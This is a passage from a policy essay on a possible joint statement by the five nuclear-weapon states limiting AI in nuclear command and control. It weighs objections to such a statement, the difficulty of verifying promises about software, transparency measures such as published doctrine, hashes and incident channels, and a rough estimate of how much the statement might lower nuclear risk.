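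This objection is mostly right about the weakest wording. But several governments have acted as if even modest promises had disadvantages. All the nuclear-armed states voted against the UN resolution or abstained, although its main demand was human control. Russia has been warier than China of formal limits on AI in nuclear systems, according to Diário de Notícias. A state that benefits from rumours that it has an automatic retaliation system would also lose some of that benefit by renouncing such systems. The objection does not apply to the clauses on warning and attacks, which would restrict things that militaries want to do.

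A statement takes up officials' time. Pranay Vaddi, who was responsible for arms control on Joe Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk how nuclear specialists reacted when the subject first came up: "We have a lot of other problems." If an American president could get only one concession from China, advance notice of missile launches might be more useful than a sentence about AI. But the choice is rarely that simple, because China has refused some nuclear agreements while accepting the sentence about AI.

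Vagueness is a more serious problem. Kimball (2026) complains in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the principle of a human in the loop has "no agreed definitions, rules of the road, or accountability mechanisms". Two governments could sign the same statement and run their warning centres in opposite ways. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) therefore argues that cooperative agreements must turn the principle into operational safeguards.

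Vague words also make agreement possible, so a stricter text might attract fewer signatures. One solution is to keep the statement short and attach a list of examples. The five states might disagree about "human control" in general but agree that software must not send a launch order unless a person has approved it. Each example they could not agree on would at least show where they differed. The list could grow later without renegotiating the main text.

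Russia's objection to terms such as "meaningful human control" affects some drafts more than others. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia also objects to "explainability", which is one of the Future of Life Institute's main principles, so it would probably refuse that framework as it stands. The drafters could avoid the disputed terms by describing actions, as in "A person must authorise each use at the time". They could also borrow from Russia's 2026 report, which, according to Kimball, gives human judgment a "decisive role" and describes this as "an immutable constant".

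Better wording may not be enough. If Russia wants to keep its options open for Perimeter or later AI systems, it will find other objections. Offering a text without the disputed terms would test this. If Russia still refused, the other four states could sign without it, but the statement would then not cover the state whose automatic system causes the most concern.

A statement by the five would leave out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. These four hold a small share of the world's nuclear warheads but may account for a much larger share of the danger. India and Pakistan are neighbours with very short warning times. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. The law does not specify whether a machine or a standing order would start that strike.

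The usual reply is to begin with the five and add others later, as the Future of Life Institute suggests. India and Pakistan would be the easiest to add, because they have already endorsed human control. The NPT does not recognise them as nuclear-weapon states, however, and the five would not want a statement on AI to do so. A separate document open to any "nuclear-armed state" would avoid this difficulty. Israel would be harder to include, because it does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons and so could hardly make promises about how it commands them. North Korea seems unlikely to join, but that is a poor reason for the others to do nothing.

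The last objection is that a rule about launch might legitimise AI everywhere else. A signatory could answer critics of its AI warning system by pointing out that the five states had considered the subject and banned only automatic launch. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) warned, four days before Biden and Xi agreed on their sentence, that existing initiatives did not adequately address decision support or autonomous weapons. In the two years since, neither government has publicly extended the sentence to early warning or to a leader's briefings.

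Drafters could add a sentence saying that the statement does not endorse any use of AI it leaves out, and set a date for a review. The sentence would be easy to add, but only the review date would put pressure on anyone. The remarks by STRATCOM's commander also suggest that militaries are not waiting for permission to use AI, which weakens the objection. Without a statement, they would have no agreed limits at all. The risk of legitimising AI is greatest if leaders treat a promise about launch as sufficient. Scharre and Depp, who had argued for the 2024 sentence, call it "a valuable first step" and say that much work remains.

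### Why software can't be counted like missiles

Inspectors have verified many nuclear agreements by measuring physical things. Fujimoto and Benz give an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the similar-looking SS-25. The two missiles had different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons the warheads gave off, without exposing the design of either missile.

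No similar measurement exists for AI. A trained model is a file that a technician can copy, hide or delete within minutes. It can run on ordinary computers that a warning centre would need anyway. A state could also change the software as soon as inspectors left, just as it could change missile targets. Researchers are trying to work out how neural networks reach their answers, but Fujimoto and Benz write that the methods for doing so cannot yet provide evidence that experts would generally accept.

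A promise of human control is also hard to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* notes that countries may have no means of verifying human control of one another's nuclear weapons. A state could invite visitors to watch two officers approve an order and turn their keys, but this would not prove that there was no other way to launch the weapons.

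The dispute over nuclear testing shows how hard verification is even when there is something physical to detect. The United States accuses China of conducting a very small nuclear explosion, equivalent to about 10 tons of explosive, in June 2020. Six years later the two governments still disagreed. CNN reported in October 2026 that China had proposed reciprocal visits to nuclear laboratories, but senior Chinese officials denied this to the Arms Control Association. The five states would have far less evidence in a dispute over a computer file.

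A check is more useful when a cheating state is less likely to pass it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival is keeping its promise, and it watches a demonstration that an honest state would pass 99% of the time and a cheating state 90% of the time. A pass should raise its estimate only to about 52%. If a cheating state would pass just 30% of the time, the estimate should rise to about 77%. Most demonstrations that a state could safely give of its nuclear software, such as a staged drill, are ones that a cheating state would pass almost as often as an honest one.

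### What states could show without revealing secrets

Published doctrine is the simplest option. The Future of Life Institute and the Geneva experts both want all five states to publish their nuclear doctrines, with a section on AI. A rival might not believe a published doctrine, but the state's own officers would have to follow it, and a lawmaker or auditor could ask whether they did. This internal effect would be stronger in the United States, Britain and France, where legislatures and the press can ask such questions, than in China and Russia. Publication might therefore bind the Western states more tightly than their rivals.

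Exchanging definitions would help clear up honest misunderstandings. The five have already written a joint glossary of nuclear terms, and both Geneva texts suggest extending it to AI. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy adds that discussing terms would be a good way to start talks. If China explained that it did not count satellites as part of NC3, the others would know that a Chinese promise about NC3 did not cover satellites. The states need definitions to establish what compliance would mean, although definitions cannot show whether anyone is complying.

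States could also report each year how many serious false alarms they had and whether a trained model contributed to any of them. After the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, senators and government auditors disclosed how many conferences the command posts had held and what had gone wrong, without revealing launch codes or war plans. Kimball wants governments to report regularly to a standing international group of experts. A government would be tempted to leave out its worst incidents, but several years of reports would be harder to falsify consistently than a single statement.

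Governments could also use a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing even one character of the file produces a different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the file. Every year, a government could give its rivals the string for its warning software and keep the software secret. If a false alarm later caused a crisis, it could let an agreed examiner see the file and confirm that it matched the string. This would stop the government from showing the examiner a version cleaned up after the event. It would not prove that the file had been running in the bunker, and few militaries would let a foreigner examine the software. The string might still be useful within one country, for an auditor with the necessary clearance.

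Independent audits would provide stronger evidence, though mainly to the state that allows them. An American auditor could search NC3 for trained models, but China would have little reason to trust the result. Fujimoto and Benz point out that private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led that of nuclear weapons. A defence ministry could therefore require every contractor to declare in writing whether its product contains a trained model, and penalise false declarations. This would reduce the chance that a state unknowingly broke its promise.

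An incident channel reveals little until an incident occurs. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent as saying that the channel between the United States and China is meant to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. If one government reported a minor accident that the other had not noticed, it would be giving up some secrecy to build trust, which would be better evidence of good faith than a published doctrine. If it reported only incidents that its rival had already detected, the channel would still help to explain them. A long silence could mean either that there had been no incidents or that nobody was reporting them.

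As with detargeting, these measures suit promises that a state would want to keep for its own safety even if others cheated, but are much less suitable for promises that would leave it vulnerable if its rivals broke them. The model clause on attacks comes closest to the second kind. A state that trusted it and neglected its cyber defences would be making a serious mistake.

### How much a statement might lower the risk

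For a 2024 study, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests. The median expert put the chance of nuclear weapons killing at least 10 million people by 2045 at 5%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

These figures provide a baseline, but an estimate of a joint statement's effect also needs three guesses:

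relative reduction in risk = a × b × c

Here a is the share of the risk that comes from accidental or unauthorised use, b is the share of that part which involves AI in ways the statement covers, and c is the share of those cases that the statement would prevent. If a were 25% and b and c were both 20%, the total risk would fall by 1%. The experts' figure would drop from 5% to 4.95%, and the superforecasters' from 1% to 0.99%. A catastrophe is defined as killing at least 10 million people, so this would save an average of at least 5,000 lives on the experts' figure and 1,000 on the superforecasters'. That would be well worth a few months of diplomacy, even though the change in risk is too small to detect.

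The same calculation shows that a badly designed statement could easily do harm. It puts accidental and unauthorised use without AI at 20% of the total risk. If the five states gave up AI that filtered out false alarms, and this made such use 5% more likely, the increase would cancel the entire gain from the statement. The clause requiring officers to have unprocessed sensor data avoids most of this danger because it lets the states keep the filter.

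The value of c depends most on the wording. In their War on the Rocks article, Saltini and Pan think that stopping AI from launching weapons by itself would barely lower the danger of an accidental launch. If they are right, c is close to zero for a statement that covers only launch authority. The value of such a statement would then have to come from indirect effects. It might lead to talks on warning systems, for example, as the Geneva statement of 1985 led to a study of risk reduction centres. A clause that changed what officers see on their screens could prevent some accidents directly, even if no talks followed.
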